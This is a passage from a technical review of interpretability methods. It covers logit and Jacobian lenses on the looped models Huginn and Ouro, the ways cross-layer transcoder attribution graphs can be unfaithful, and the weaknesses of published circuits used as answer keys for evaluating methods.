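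If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result should have risen in the logit lens's ranking before the final one. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few repetitions, and the final result was generally ahead. In most examples the two swapped ranks around the sixth repetition, and Lu and colleagues left this for later work. They concluded that there was little evidence of a hidden chain of reasoning, but noted that one might exist in a form their tools couldn't detect.

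Their own results give reason to doubt the lens. At the fourth layer of the repeated block, the plain lens produced words such as "friendships". When they passed the same vectors through the coda before the output layer, nearly all the top predictions were numbers. At the first layer, the plain lens worked better and the coda gave words such as "answer". They therefore chose the best layer for each readout, but they took only one reading per repetition, and four layers could easily complete both steps of a short sum between two readings.

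Lu and colleagues did not use probes. Sesodia and colleagues think this may partly explain the weak result, because in their own looped models the logit lens often missed steps that probes could detect. They add that Huginn's training may also have discouraged a regular chain, because it used a random number of repetitions each time and adjusted the weights based on only the last eight. Their own models always used the same number of repetitions and could divide the work accordingly.

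*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* provides a closer look at Huginn. Where the logit lens ignores the remaining layers, the Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to the vector at one depth, h_v, affects the vector at a later depth, h_t, averaged over many texts:

J_v = E[∂h_t / ∂h_v]

The lens applies this matrix to h_v before using the output layer. On Huginn, it works only over about two repetitions, so a reading aimed at the final layer misses most of the computation. The researchers fitted a separate lens for each repetition. With fewer, unevenly spaced lenses, the varying distances had made concepts seem to build up gradually over the loop. This pattern disappeared with the full set.

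With these lenses, they found that Huginn settles some answers very early. Asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, it ranked "Tokyo" first by the second or third repetition and kept it there. To find out how the model maintains such answers, they replaced the encoded prompt, which Huginn rereads at every repetition, with one that differed by one word. Even when they made the change at the twelfth of 16 repetitions, Huginn switched to the new prompt's answer every time. It can evidently work out these answers in about four repetitions, so most of the loop maintains a result instead of extending a chain. This fits another finding by Lu and colleagues, that Huginn's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems without written reasoning rose from 3.1 percent with four repetitions to 4.9 percent with 32, and did not improve with up to 256. With written reasoning, it reached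 24.9 percent.

The weak evidence for steps in Huginn therefore has at least two explanations. The lens may have missed the steps, or the model may do little serial reasoning of this kind. Some of the 67 selected answers could have been lucky guesses, because the model's accuracy was low and the answers were single digits.

The sushi question has two steps, identifying a country and then naming its capital. Researchers began looking for such hidden steps in language models in 2024, and both Fu and colleagues and *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cite that early work. A 2025 follow-up tested whether models could still answer such questions without shortcuts, such as having seen the start and the answer together in training. According to Curth and colleagues, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no evidence that models use their later layers to combine partial results on multi-step factual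 questions. That study averaged over all the words of an answer, which could have hidden an effect at the word where the steps matter.

The newer lens gives more positive results on individual questions. Ouro, another looped model, repeats a stack of 48 layers four times. On the riddle about the boot-shaped country, which never mentions Italy, the lens showed only words such as "footwear" in the first loop, then showed "Italy" from the second loop on. When the riddle asked for the country's currency before 2002, signs of "Italy" grew stronger over the loops, while signs of the plausible wrong answer, "euro", faded after the second. Ouro answered correctly, but Huginn answered "euro", and the lens showed almost no trace of Italy in it.

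The order in Ouro is what a two-step solution would produce, and the failure in Huginn is also consistent with one. But these results come from a few prompts and show only that the concept is readable. A causal test on Huginn that swapped concepts in two-step questions succeeded in only 5 of 90 cases.

### Attribution graphs on known mechanisms

An attribution graph is meant to find a model's steps without the list of possible steps that probes need in advance. *Circuit Tracing*, from 2025, builds one by replacing the model's MLPs with a more readable component, usually a cross-layer transcoder. This is an auxiliary network that reads the input to each MLP and reproduces the outputs of that layer and all later ones, using a small number of active features. The graph then shows which features influenced one another and the answer on a particular prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from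 five organisations, have since replicated and extended the method.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire tested circuit tracing on how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Others had already studied this mechanism by hand and found MLP neurons that suppress years before the given one and promote years after it.

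The graph correctly showed a path from the last digits of the year to the prediction, and many of its features responded to large numbers. But it matched the manual account only loosely and looks more like a collection of special cases. One of the most influential features promoted years above about 60 regardless of the starting year, and another had an effect only when the starting year was 11. Others promoted even numbers after odd ones, or multiples of five, and one promoted small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

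This may be because GPT-2 really uses such rules and the manual study smoothed them over by averaging across prompts. Another possible reason is that Goodfire selected features from only one prompt, which would favour features specific to the year 1711. The transcoder could also have introduced the special cases. The manual circuit is uncertain too, so the comparison can't show which explanation is correct.

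Toy models with known mechanisms show that a transcoder can memorise special cases that the original network does not. Suppose a layer computes the absolute values of three numbers, and the input (1, 1, 1) is very common in the training data. A transcoder that copied the layer's mechanism would activate three features on this input, one for each number. But training rewards the transcoder for using few features, so it may learn a single feature that detects this input and outputs all three absolute values. Its output would be correct, but it would use a different mechanism from the layer.

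A cross-layer transcoder can also turn a serial computation into a parallel one. Consider a network with three binary inputs in which layer 1 computes A = x AND y, and layer 2 computes B = A AND z. A transcoder can reproduce both layers exactly with two features that read only the original inputs:

| Feature in layer 1 | Writes to layer 1 | Writes to layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x AND y AND z | A | B |
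| x AND y AND NOT z | A | – |

When all three inputs are 1, the faithful description needs two active features, A and then B. The transcoder needs only one, so training it to use few features favours the unfaithful description. Its graph shows B coming directly from the inputs, although the network computes B from A. Researchers found this behaviour when they trained cross-layer transcoders on a Boolean toy model, where deep chains became sums of shallow circuits.

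This is a serious problem for studying serial computation, because the error is biased toward fewer hops. A graph with few hops is therefore weak evidence that the model works in parallel, while one with many hops is somewhat better evidence of a chain, since training discourages many hops. Even then, the transcoder's intermediate features could still be wrong. Replacing one layer at a time leaves less room to misrepresent the computation, because the substitute must reproduce each layer's output from that layer's own input.

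Researchers can also avoid the substitute by tracing circuits directly through the model's own MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that the neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. The nodes of the resulting graph are at least real parts of the model. Researchers could use compiled and planted circuits to check whether the graph recovers the right number of steps.

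### Published circuits as the answer key

The true mechanism of a pretrained model is unknown, so researchers often use circuits from earlier studies as the standard. Geng and colleagues' work on misranked circuits showed one weakness of this approach. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found others when they asked an AI agent to explain the components of six published circuits, in models from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, designed its own patching and logit lens experiments. A second language model judged whether its explanations matched the published ones.

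The agent seemed fairly successful, but the comparison was unreliable in both directions. Some disagreements came from mistakes in the answer key. One attention head in Pythia-160M is labeled a "previous-token head" in published work, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to that token in only 42 percent of cases. In LLaMA-7B, several heads reported to help retrieve the contents of a box did not do so consistently.

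High agreement with the published analyses could also come from Claude's knowledge of the literature. Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A version that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own did about as well as the full agent.

When many tasks share a component, a label such as "previous-token" can be right for a particular study but wrong as a general description, because a head may do one job on that study's prompts and another elsewhere. In a supposedly serial circuit, such a label could misdescribe what a step computes, and a method that correctly found a different step would lose points.

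Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need expert labels. It measures whether components described as having similar functions are interchangeable in the model. The test could expose a description that groups unlike components together, but two components can be interchangeable and still be described wrongly. Planted circuits avoid some of these difficulties, but they are much simpler than the circuits that researchers want to understand.

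### What a test on a known model can prove

Failure on an easy model whose mechanism is known can be more informative than success, as Thurnherr and Scheurer argue of Tracr models. In a made-up example, half of all methods are reliable on large language models. Reliable methods pass an easy test 95 percent of the time, and unreliable ones pass it 70 percent of the time because the test lacks the complications that would expose them. Passing raises the chance that a method is reliable from 50 to only 58 percent, while failing lowers it to 14 percent.

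The argument depends on the first of these pass rates, which is already in doubt because of ACDC's poor result on list reversal. If reliable methods failed the test as often as unreliable ones, the result would provide no evidence about whether a method is reliable.

Knowing why a method failed is therefore more useful than knowing only that it failed. The logit lens failed on the compiled "x" counter, and it could fail the same way on any model that stores a result where the output layer doesn't read it. Huginn's fourth layer seems to be a real example. By contrast, edge attribution patching may have done poorly on planted circuits only because those circuits have small gradients.

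A successful test is more informative when it includes complications that might defeat the method. If a method recovers one circuit from a network with no other tasks, it has not been tested on shared components or backup routes. *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) moved a little closer to realistic conditions by studying transformers that had to handle several kinds of statistical problem. Each kind favoured a different solution method, such as one that assumes few relevant variables or one that resists outliers. Using probes and patching with matched controls, the researchers found internal variables that tracked the choice of solution method and influenced the answers. They knew which solution method suited each problem, but not which one the network ran, and they state that their results do not establish the same behaviour in pretrained language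 models.

A method's record on test models can't replace evidence from the large model itself. The box study is persuasive mainly because its account of the "removed" tag predicted errors that nobody had been looking for and that then occurred. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report growing calls for interpretability claims of this kind, which others can reproduce and could disprove. The family stories would suit such a test because every partial relation has a name that the logit lens could show. Researchers could predict which name should appear at each stage, replace "son" with "brother" partway through, and check whether the final answer changes from "grandson" to "nephew".
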